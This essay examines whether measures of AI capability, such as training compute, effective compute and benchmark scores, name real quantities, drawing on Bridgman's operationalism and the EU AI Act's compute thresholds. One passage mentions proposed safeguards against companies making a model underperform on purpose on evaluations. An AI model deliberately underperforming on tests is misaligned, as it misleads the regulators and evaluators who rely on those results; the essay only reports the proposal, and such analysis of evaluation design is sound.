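# Do measures of AI capability and danger name real quantities or only measuring procedures?

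## What is the difference between a quantity and an operational definition?

People describe artificial intelligence systems with numbers, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its score on a test, or an estimate of the harm it could do. Each number comes from a procedure, and people usually take it to be the amount of something, such as skill or risk, that exists whether or not anyone runs the procedure. This becomes a problem when two procedures give different rankings. Suppose two teams want to know which of two language models is the better programmer. One team gives both models 100 short exercises, and model A solves 90 while model B solves 80. The other team gives them 20 bugs to fix in large, old programs, and A fixes 3 while B fixes 7. Neither team has made a mistake, and whether their results conflict at all depends on what "better programmer" means.

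The phrase could be shorthand for "solves more of these hundred exercises". That would be an operational definition, which gives a term's meaning as the outcome of a stated procedure. If the first team defines the phrase that way and counts correctly, it cannot be wrong about who the better programmer is, and the second team has studied something else. Most people would rather say that programming skill comes in degrees and that both teams measure it imperfectly. Skill would then be a conceptual quantity, a property that comes in degrees and that no single procedure defines, so any measurement of it can be wrong.

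Psychologists have dealt with this distinction for a century. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operational definitions in psychology, takes anger as an example. A researcher cannot measure anger directly, so she records the loudness of a person's voice or his blood pressure. Green thinks most psychologists believe there is a real state of anger behind such symptoms. On that view, the decibel reading is the measure and anger is what it measures. A prison officer may care only about whether the man is going to hit someone. Loudness, anger and violence do not always occur together, since a loud man may just be hard of hearing and an angry one may never hit anyone. A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about because they expect the two to vary together.

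### Pressure where the gauges failed

Operationalism is the view that a concept means no more than the procedures used to measure it. Its reluctant founder was Percy Williams Bridgman (1882–1961), a Harvard experimental physicist who won the Nobel Prize for work on very high pressures. According to the *Award ceremony speech* (Lindh, 1946), the pressure limit before him was 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 3,000 times atmospheric pressure. Bridgman invented a seal that grew tighter as the pressure rose. With it he made pressures of up to 100,000 kilograms per square centimetre available for research, and in certain cases he exceeded 400,000.

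At the pressures Bridgman reached, every existing gauge broke down, so he needed another way to tell what the pressure was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces much of his philosophy to this problem, and his early papers support that account. Kemble and Birch's *Percy Williams Bridgman* (1970) reports that his first concern seems to have been establishing a sound pressure scale, ahead of reaching higher pressures.

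Bridgman built his pressure scale in stages. His primary instrument was a free-piston gauge, in which known weights press down on a piston of known area until they balance the fluid beneath. The pressure is the force divided by the area, corrected for effects such as the slight compression of the steel. He also wanted a gauge he could seal inside a leak-free apparatus, so he used a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes with pressure. An earlier experimenter had found that this change was linear up to about 4,200 atmospheres. In 1911 Bridgman compared the coil with a piston gauge that worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre and found that the change stayed linear to at least 12,000. To calibrate other gauges, he used a fixed point, the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre.

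For Bridgman, "pressure" stood for weights on a piston in one place and for the resistance of a wire in another, and each time he broke his own pressure record he needed yet another way to measure it. He could hardly avoid noticing that the word covered different procedures, though an ordinary user of the word never notices this.

Einstein's special theory of relativity pushed Bridgman in the same direction. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein pointed out that finding out requires a procedure, such as checking whether light from both events reaches the midpoint between them at the same time, and that the result depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman concluded that physicists would have been ready for relativity if they had paid attention to what they did when they measured.

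### The thesis of 1927

Bridgman (1927) wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". A physical concept is defined by the physical operations a person performs to get the number, and a mathematical concept by mental operations. On this view, a concept with no corresponding operation has no meaning. Newton, for example, had written of an absolute time that flows without regard to anything external. Because nobody can measure such a time, Bridgman called it meaningless rather than non-existent.

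His main example is length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts the repetitions. To measure a large tract of land, a surveyor does this only along a base line, then sights distant points from both ends of the line and calculates the other distances from the angles. Those are angles between beams of light, and the calculation assumes that light travels straight and that space is Euclidean. For the moon, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that uses no rod, which is to time a light signal there and back. The round trip takes about 2.56 seconds and light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away.

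Bridgman held that two sets of operations define two concepts, and that each should have its own name. He allowed people to keep one name if the new operations give the same numbers as the old ones, within experimental error, wherever both can be carried out. Even then, he thought the shared name was only a convenience, because a more accurate instrument might one day show that the two sets of numbers differ.

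Bridgman's treatment of very small lengths best shows why the condition matters. Physicists in the 1920s said that the planes of atoms in a certain crystal lie 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart. They got the figure by applying the wave theory of light to X-ray data, and could not confirm it with a ruler. But from the spacing and the density of the crystal they could work out the weight of a single atom, and from that weight the densities of other crystals containing the same atoms. These densities agreed well with measurement. Physicists also said that an electron is about 10⁻¹³ centimetres across. That figure came from solving the equations of electrodynamics, and whether those equations hold at so small a scale was still an open question. Testing them there would have required another way to measure such a length, and none existed. Bridgman concluded that length at that scale was no longer a separate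 concept.

In a less-read part of the book that contains his famous sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Bridgman suggests that when people call something they cannot observe directly real, they mean that several distinct operations lead to it. By that test he counted the stress inside a solid body as physically real, but not the electric field, which could be detected only through the forces and charges that define it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every new operation makes a new concept.

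### Objections and replies

In 1972 the philosopher Donald Gillies gave the simplest objection to the view that a measuring procedure defines the concept it measures. If it did, whatever number the procedure yielded would be right by definition, and there would be no point in asking whether the procedure is valid, that is, whether it yields the right numbers. Yet scientists do ask this, and they sometimes find that a procedure is not valid.

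Bridgman's own fixed point, the melting pressure of mercury, is an example. Decades later, other experimenters with far more elaborate apparatus measured it as 7,715.6 instead of 7,640, and Kemble and Birch take this to suggest an error of possibly 1 percent in the older value. If "pressure" had meant the result of Bridgman's 1911 procedure, the older value could not have been wrong, and the later experimenters would have measured a different concept with a similar name. Bridgman could reply that they carried out the same operation more carefully, but he would then need a standard for "more carefully". Green finds the same difficulty in Bridgman's ranking of some operations as better than others. Most people would say that an electronic watch measures time better than a spring-driven one, and Green argues that this makes no sense unless there is a time, apart from the watches, for them to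 measure.

An operationalist could still rank watches by how closely they agree with other watches, but a point L. J. Russell made in 1928 counts against this reply. If length measured with a ruler and length measured by surveying are different concepts, agreement between them means nothing, just as it means nothing if a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler against his chest both read 37. Even large disagreement shouldn't be a concern. Yet everyone, Bridgman included, treats agreement as good news and disagreement as a problem, so everyone seems to assume that the two procedures measure the same thing.

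Bridgman never fully met this objection. In 1927 he called agreement only a practical justification for sharing a name. By 1938 he admitted that the sentence about concepts and operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to see that validity is interesting only when a concept means more than its method of measurement. A later generation of psychologists saw this too, and they made a separate subject of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

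Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, worried in 1966 that defining concepts by measuring procedures would produce too many concepts. A careful description of measuring with a rod would have to mention the rod's temperature, the path along which someone moves it, and its speed. If any difference in the operations makes a different concept, then length measured with a ruler and length measured with a light beam are different concepts, and so are lengths measured with two rulers, or with one ruler on two days. Hempel thought the result would be unmanageable in practice and endless in theory. He also held that science aims for a simple and unified account of what people observe. He pictured scientific concepts as knots in a net, with laws as the threads between them. As scientists add concepts and laws, they sometimes revise the procedure they began with to keep the whole system simple, which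 they could not do if the procedure were the concept's meaning.

Bridgman's answer to the first part was that physicists leave out the path of the rod because experience has shown that it makes no difference, though they might have to put it back if a finer instrument showed otherwise. The second part is a deeper dispute, about the burden of proof. Hempel's critique starts from one concept of length with many measures, whereas Bridgman wanted someone to show that the many measures had one object, and he doubted that nature has a simple, unified description at all. His caution seems the right starting point for a new and poorly understood measure. As a permanent rule, though, it would prevent anyone from ever discovering that two procedures had been measuring the same thing, and the crystal checks look very like such a discovery.

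Bridgman's quarrel with Einstein was more about theories than instruments. In a 1949 volume on Einstein's philosophy, Bridgman accused him of slipping back, in general relativity, into the uncritical habits that special relativity had exposed. He had already complained in 1927 that the curvature of space-time was too remote from physical experience. Einstein replied that not every assertion in a physical theory has to be separately testable by some operation. He seems to have reasoned roughly that a theory is justified by its results as a whole, and that some concepts contribute to those results without having an operation of their own. On this view, a physicist who insisted on one operation per concept would have to give up good theories. A standard example is the wavefunction in quantum mechanics, a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate the probabilities of experimental results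 but do not read off any instrument.

Bridgman conceded this point almost completely. He had accepted from the start that some good concepts connect with measurement only indirectly. At a symposium in 1953, he said that the operational view did not restrict what theorists could invent, as long as the theory connected with measurement at some point. The physicist R. B. Lindsay remarked that this was Einstein's position.

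Another physicist, Henry Margenau, observed that if "operations" include thinking and writing, nearly every concept passes the test, and if they include only work with instruments, too many good concepts fail. Bridgman admitted that he had never properly said what makes an operation suitable. "I have created a Frankenstein", he told the same symposium, and he disowned the word operationalism. He kept the habit of looking at what people do to get a number, and he remained suspicious of any concept applied to cases where the old procedure no longer works.

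### Provisional definitions

By then psychologists had also taken up the doctrine. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had written in 1923, before Bridgman's book, that "intelligence is what the tests test". His student S. S. Stevens campaigned for "operationism" in the 1930s. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding.

Gillies's argument defeats these operational definitions if they are read literally. The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that most of the psychologists never meant them that way. In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she argues that they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage". They were saying which observable signs they took, for the time being, to indicate the thing in the world that a term refers to. Tolman did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed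 an observable sign of it to run his experiments.

Feest gave a more recent example in an interview with the editor of a psychology magazine (Sutton, 2025, *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*). In a priming test, earlier exposure to something, such as a word, affects a person's later response even if they don't remember the exposure. Researchers noticed that under some circumstances people did badly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition but well on priming tests. They inferred a separate kind of memory, implicit memory, about which they knew very little except that priming tests revealed it. Feest thinks it is perfectly reasonable to start with priming tests, which may lead to other procedures for studying the same object, but naive to say that implicit memory is nothing but what priming tests measure. *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation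 of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Feest, 2010) accordingly treats concepts as research tools.

Gillies's objection no longer applies on this reading, because a provisional definition can turn out to be a bad one. The search can still fail. Two priming tests, for example, might turn out to track different things, or nothing stable. Feest also doubts that psychological kinds have essences independent of human minds, so for her a referent need not be as independent of human interests as the mass of a stone is.

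### Three positions

This history produced three accounts of what a measured term means, and each would lead to a different conclusion about the two teams and their programming tests.

For an operationalist, the term means the procedure. On this view the teams never disagreed, because one learned about short exercises and the other about repairs. This position is clear and safe, and it often describes well what a team has shown. But an operationalist cannot call a test misleading, only uninteresting, and has trouble explaining why anyone should be pleased when two tests agree.

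Someone may instead hold that the term names a property that exists independently of any procedure. On this view, the models had some level of programming skill before either team tested them, and either test may measure it inaccurately. Someone who holds this view can explain how a test could be wrong and how another could be better, but needs a reason to think that the term names a single property. If there are several properties, or none, "programming skill" may not refer to anything definite, however precise the scores are.

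On the remaining account, a term gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws and uses. The laws are Hempel's threads. The uses recall Ludwig Wittgenstein's later idea that the meaning of a word lies in how people use it. Bridgman came close to this in 1938, when he wrote that to know what he meant by a term, one must know when he would use it. Among people, for example, practice improves programming skill, employers pay for it, and someone who can write a program can usually find the fault in another person's. A procedure is a good measure of the skill if its results fit with these other connections, and people can replace the procedure and still be measuring the same skill. The account is weaker when few connections are known. If nobody yet knows which of them hold for a language model, there may be too little to settle which of the two tests is better.

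One can combine the last two by using the network to work out which property a term names, but neither is compatible with strict operationalism.

### What the numbers permit

Bridgman warned that numbers can mislead. The number line extends to infinity and can be divided without end, so people can easily assume the same of whatever they have put numbers on. Arithmetic can mislead in a similar way. In 1946 Stevens, the Harvard operationist, published a classification of scales based on which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful.

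On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the first runner could have beaten the second by a tenth of a second or by an hour. Any other labels that kept the order would work just as well.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, as converting to Fahrenheit shows: the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. The zero is a convention, and replacing every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, loses no information.

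On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, and multiples are meaningful. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether we measure in metres or feet. We can choose only the unit, and changing it replaces each value *x* with *ax*, where *a* is a positive constant.

A measure can have a different scale from the thing it measures. A count of solved exercises is on a ratio scale, since 90 exercises are twice as many as 45. But a model that solves 90 does not necessarily have twice the programming skill of one that solves 45, and going from 45 to 50 may not take the same gain in skill as going from 85 to 90.

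## Is compute one quantity, and what is it used to measure?

Of the measures used in AI, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, seems the most likely to be a real quantity. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip performs a definite number of these whether or not anyone counts them. The count is on a ratio scale, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP contains twice as many operations as a run of 10²⁵.

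Even so, two careful people can count the operations used to produce one model and get totals that differ by a factor of three, with no arithmetic errors, because they include different work in "training".

### Counting from the model and from the chips

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers pass text through it in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much work. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

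C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips reach on average. Both formulas appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines put the peak of one common chip, Nvidia's H100, at 989 trillion operations a second and assume 50 percent utilisation in their examples. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would take about 42 days to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who knows only the size of the cluster and the dates has to guess the utilisation.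 Over the same 42 days, the chips would have performed 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent utilisation and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 60 percent.

Counting from the model can also give the wrong answer. The factor of six holds for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them on each token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23.

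A person who has both counts can check one against the other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, list agreement between the two methods among the ways to verify a training run that a company has declared. Bridgman could similarly check his piston against his coil of wire. The two counts of operations share few assumptions, so if they agree, the natural explanation is that both found the actual number.

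A hardware-based count and the formula 6 × P × D do not cover exactly the same operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. A hardware-based count can include this repeated work, but the formula leaves it out, and the Commission lets companies leave it out too.

### Which operations belong to the training

Suppose that 10 of the 15 trillion tokens came from another model of the same size, which the developer ran to write training text. Generating a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so generating all 10 trillion takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for training gives 1.1 × 10²⁵. The difference matters legally because EU law attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

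The European Commission asks companies to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and it does include the generation of synthetic data, with a condition. If the data are not public, the company must count the operations that produced them, even for samples it threw away. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count, because it needed the 100 to find the 10. If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, none of the operations need count. The 100-billion-parameter model then has at least three values:

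| Operations in the count | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, or training plus synthetic data that are public | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training plus private synthetic data, every sample kept | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training plus private synthetic data, one sample in ten kept | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That is a sensible administrative reason, but it is unrelated to how many operations the chips performed or how good the model is. As the rule is worded, a developer could lower a model's counted training compute by posting its synthetic data on the internet.

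The count includes rejected samples but leaves out exploratory runs and failed experiments in generating data, because these improve the model only through the lessons people draw from them. It also leaves out the training of a large "teacher" model whose outputs a company uses to train a smaller "student" model, a technique called distillation. A company might use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher and then count only a small fraction of that for a student that can do much of what the teacher can.

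Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well, has become a large part of training. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention it. The general rule clearly covers the adjustments to the parameters. The attempts, including failed ones, look like private synthetic data, so they presumably count as well. Companies need not count the training of a separate model that scores the attempts, but no explicit rule covers the operations this model performs while scoring. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and counts integer as well as floating-point operations.

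Another choice is how to count operations of different precision. A chip can do arithmetic on numbers written with 16 binary digits (bits), or with 8 or fewer. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but they are less precise. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the compute figure for a month of work on the same chips.

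The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, it includes only the operations that contribute directly to changing the parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, including the compute used to generate synthetic data. The imaginary model therefore has 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the first definition and 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the second. Companies need only estimate the figure to within 30 percent, so if one reports 9 × 10²⁴, the actual figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

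Compute is still a real quantity, because the number of operations a set of chips performed between two dates is a matter of fact that people can get wrong. "Training compute" is the number of operations within a boundary that somebody has to choose. Once the boundary is chosen, there are at least two procedures for finding the amount and either can be mistaken, so the term still isn't operationally defined by how it is measured. But each sensible boundary gives its own amount, so figures from different companies are comparable only if they use the same boundary.

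### Effective compute

Researchers often want a figure that also reflects how well a developer used the operations, because better methods now get a given result with far fewer operations than ten years ago. Effective compute is the number of operations an older reference method would have needed for the same result. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the old one did with 10²⁵, the run has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new method has a multiplier of ten. The result is usually pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

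It is tempting to treat the multiplier as a fixed property of the method, so that one could multiply any FLOP count by it. Whether that works depends on how loss falls as compute grows. Researchers have found that the part of the loss which training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute. Write it as a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. The effective compute C′ of a new run is the amount at which the old method would have reached the same loss, so a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

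C′ / C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If they differ, the multiplier changes with the size of the run, and even a small difference can have a large effect. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, for example, the last exponent is 0.2, so the multiplier is ten times as large for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as for one of 10²⁰ FLOP.

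In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested which of these cases holds. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing the period's main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Published results on other innovations added less than another factor of ten. They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token after another, and the transformer, on which today's language models are built. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating it to large runs brought the total gain they could account for to a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

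They concluded that progress had been much slower for small models than people had assumed, and that any estimate of progress depends heavily on the older method used for comparison. The estimated gain is enormous when measured from the LSTM but modest when measured from an early transformer. The extrapolation is weak because nobody has trained an LSTM at the largest scales to check it, but the conclusion that the gain depends on scale is based on experiments at sizes they did train.

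Effective compute also depends on which result is chosen for the comparison. A better selection of training text could cut the compute needed for a given mathematics score by a factor of ten while hardly affecting translation. If the old method levels off before it reaches the chosen result, no amount of compute would have been enough, so effective compute is undefined.

Effective compute therefore depends on the reference method, result and scale chosen, much as converting an old salary into today's money depends on which goods one prices. Once the method, result and scale are stated, there is a fact about how much compute the reference method would have needed, and an estimate of it can be wrong. If they are not stated, the claim that a model has "ten times the effective compute" is incomplete.

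### A law that separates the concept from the number

Most people who cite a FLOP count use it as a proxy for what a model can do, not because they care about operations or efficiency. Compute is useful for this because performance improves fairly steadily with training compute across many language models, and a company knows its compute before the model exists. But the relation holds only among models of a similar kind. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In its examples, a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might only play chess or only turn speech into text.

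EU legislators wrote this imperfection into the AI Act. The Act's stricter duties, which include testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft, apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This is a conceptual quantity in the sense of the previous section. Under a separate paragraph of *Article 51*, which the Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

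A provider, the company that puts a model on the market under its name, may contest the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts, and it can send its arguments with the notification. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects it to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast test results, and weighs this evidence together with how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because in its view the risk is still present even if safeguards reduce it. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

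Errors in the other direction are also possible. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP may still have high-impact capabilities, and it belongs to the class as soon as it has them. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. If the legislators had defined an advanced model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, neither kind of error could occur. They did not, so it makes sense to ask Gillies's question of whether the procedure yields the right answers. The Act's preamble, in the passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, even says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities.

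The separation is less complete in practice, because compute will determine how most companies' models are classified. When the Commission issued its guidelines, compute was the only measure that obliged a provider to notify anyone. A provider above the compute threshold has to notify the Commission and argue its case, whereas one below it can stay silent, and the Commission has to find the model itself.

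The Commission says that "the most advanced models" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As the frontier advances, the presumption therefore applies to more and more models that are far behind it.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, images or video. The choice of example models affected this threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, the consultation paper had proposed 10²². Its examples included several models below 10²³ that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research. The Commission decided that these were unrepresentative, removed them, and raised the threshold tenfold.

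### Modified models

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The Commission again used compute to decide when the result is a new model with a new provider. If the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the company that made it normally becomes a provider. If the original had systemic risk, the new provider takes on the stricter duties as well. The threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. When the original developer trains its own model further, however, the Commission regards it as the same model, no matter how much compute the developer uses.

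The rule uses a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. When it wrote the rule, the Commission expected few modifications to reach one third.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters trained the open Qwen3.5 model further for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, and the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The model's average score on a broad set of tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, which put it ahead of several models that large AI companies had released months after the ones the original competed with. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

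A B200 can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 368 of them running at half speed for three weeks would perform about 7 × 10²³. That is more than a third of the original model's compute only if the original took less than about 2 × 10²⁴. When a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. The Thomson run falls between these two numbers, so the same training would make the company a provider if it started from an ordinary model, but not if it started from one with systemic risk. The difference comes entirely from the substitute figure, because the change in the model would be the same.

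### Testing the capability instead

If capability is what matters, the Commission could try to measure it directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe how it might do so in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They point out that a model's capability can depend greatly on the quality of its training data, which a FLOP count does not reflect.

Their method combines a model's scores on existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and the engineering of AI systems into one weighted score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores which best captures the differences between models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches that of a reference model. Their worked example uses four of the tests and more than 30 models, with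 GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the reference. To save effort, they would not further test a model that does badly on individual tests. They also propose measures against companies making a model underperform on purpose, and suggest revising the tests, the threshold and the reference every six months.

This comes closer to the concept than compute does, but it also requires choices. Hobbhahn and his co-authors leave the authorities to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. With GPT-4o as the reference, the method would by now pick out many models far behind the most advanced, so the six-monthly revision is essential. They acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the weighted score means, and that the results may shift as the population of models and tests changes. Because the method can only test models that already exist, it cannot replace a warning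 before training.

### The argument over thresholds

That early warning was central to the best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability and risk, a company can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can verify it. They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy, so they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter to trigger notification and testing, and to base a company's required precautions on the test results.

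In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model a great deal without using more training compute. She argued that governments that set a fixed threshold were overestimating how well anyone can predict what a model can do from its scale.

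These positions are closer than they seem. A filter only has to miss few of the models that matter at the time a regulator uses it, and it can do this without a law connecting compute with capability. Hooker's argument shows that a number chosen in one year is likely to fail within a few years, but it does not rule out a number that works in a given year.

Later developments have supported her point about operations outside training. Using a finished model, which is called inference, takes further operations. Developers have found that a model which reasons at length, or makes many attempts and picks the best, can solve problems that it would otherwise fail. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold with the American and British arrangements and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of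 training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make up the difference during inference. The ratio will vary from task to task, and there may be little gain on tasks where nobody can recognise the best of many attempts.

The EU's rules count the operations a model uses to generate a page of private text if its developer trains on that page, but not if the model generates the same page for a customer. This is consistent for a measure of training, but incomplete for a measure of what the model can do for the customer, which also depends on the operations it uses to respond.

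Yet even Ansari considers thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine, though not sufficient. Nothing has replaced compute as a measure available before training. Verification has turned out weaker than Heim and Koessler hoped. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies in the United States to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

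### Revising the number

On the argument above, a compute threshold is defensible as long as someone keeps it up to date. Article 51 of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold and add other indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. But the Act contains no formula or timetable, so the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

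There is a strong case that the EU AI Act's compute threshold is already out of date. Ansari's paper on hardware cites an estimate that the compute behind the largest models doubles about every six months. At that pace it would have grown 64-fold in the three years since the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues, a group that includes Heim, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The review would matter more than the new number, since compute growing at the same pace would catch up with a tenfold rise in about 20 months.

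Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. By the following April it had still not committed to a position, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold within months.

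The official text as of 27 July 2026 includes amendments to other parts of the Act, but the compute threshold is still 10²⁵. Six days later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. In June it had appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose work includes the classification of models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Hobbhahn is a member, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. The panel met on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists discussions of evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but none of the compute threshold.

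## Does a benchmark score measure anything beyond the benchmark?

One can test a model instead of counting the operations that went into it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MATH, for example, consists of 12,500 competition problems, and a developer might report that its model solved 62.5 percent of them. Most readers would take that score as information about the model's mathematical ability.

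On a strict reading, the figure means only that answers to 62.5 percent of these problems counted as correct under the scoring rule. This is Boring's view that intelligence is what the tests test, applied to a machine. It is clear and easy to check, and it stops people from inferring "reasons like a mathematician" from "solved these problems" without noticing.

### The argument from error

People who use benchmarks do not treat scores this way, though, and the clearest sign is what they count as a mistake. The argument applies Gillies's objection to benchmark scores:

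1. If a score means only the share of these items that this rule marked right, then a correctly counted score cannot be wrong.
2. People treat some correctly counted scores as wrong or worthless. They correct answer keys, discount items that a model saw in training, and distrust scores that a developer trained for.
3. They are right to do so.
4. So a score does not mean only that share, and people use it to find out about something else.

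The second premise is easy to confirm. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in current theoretical physics from specialists, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess or look up. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programs it wrote itself, got a final score of 49 out of 50. The organisers initially thought it had got several more wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

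On the strict reading, nothing had gone wrong the first time, because the organisers accurately counted the differences between Astra's answers and the key. Yet the specialists had made mistakes and fixed them, and nobody involved described this as inventing a second benchmark.

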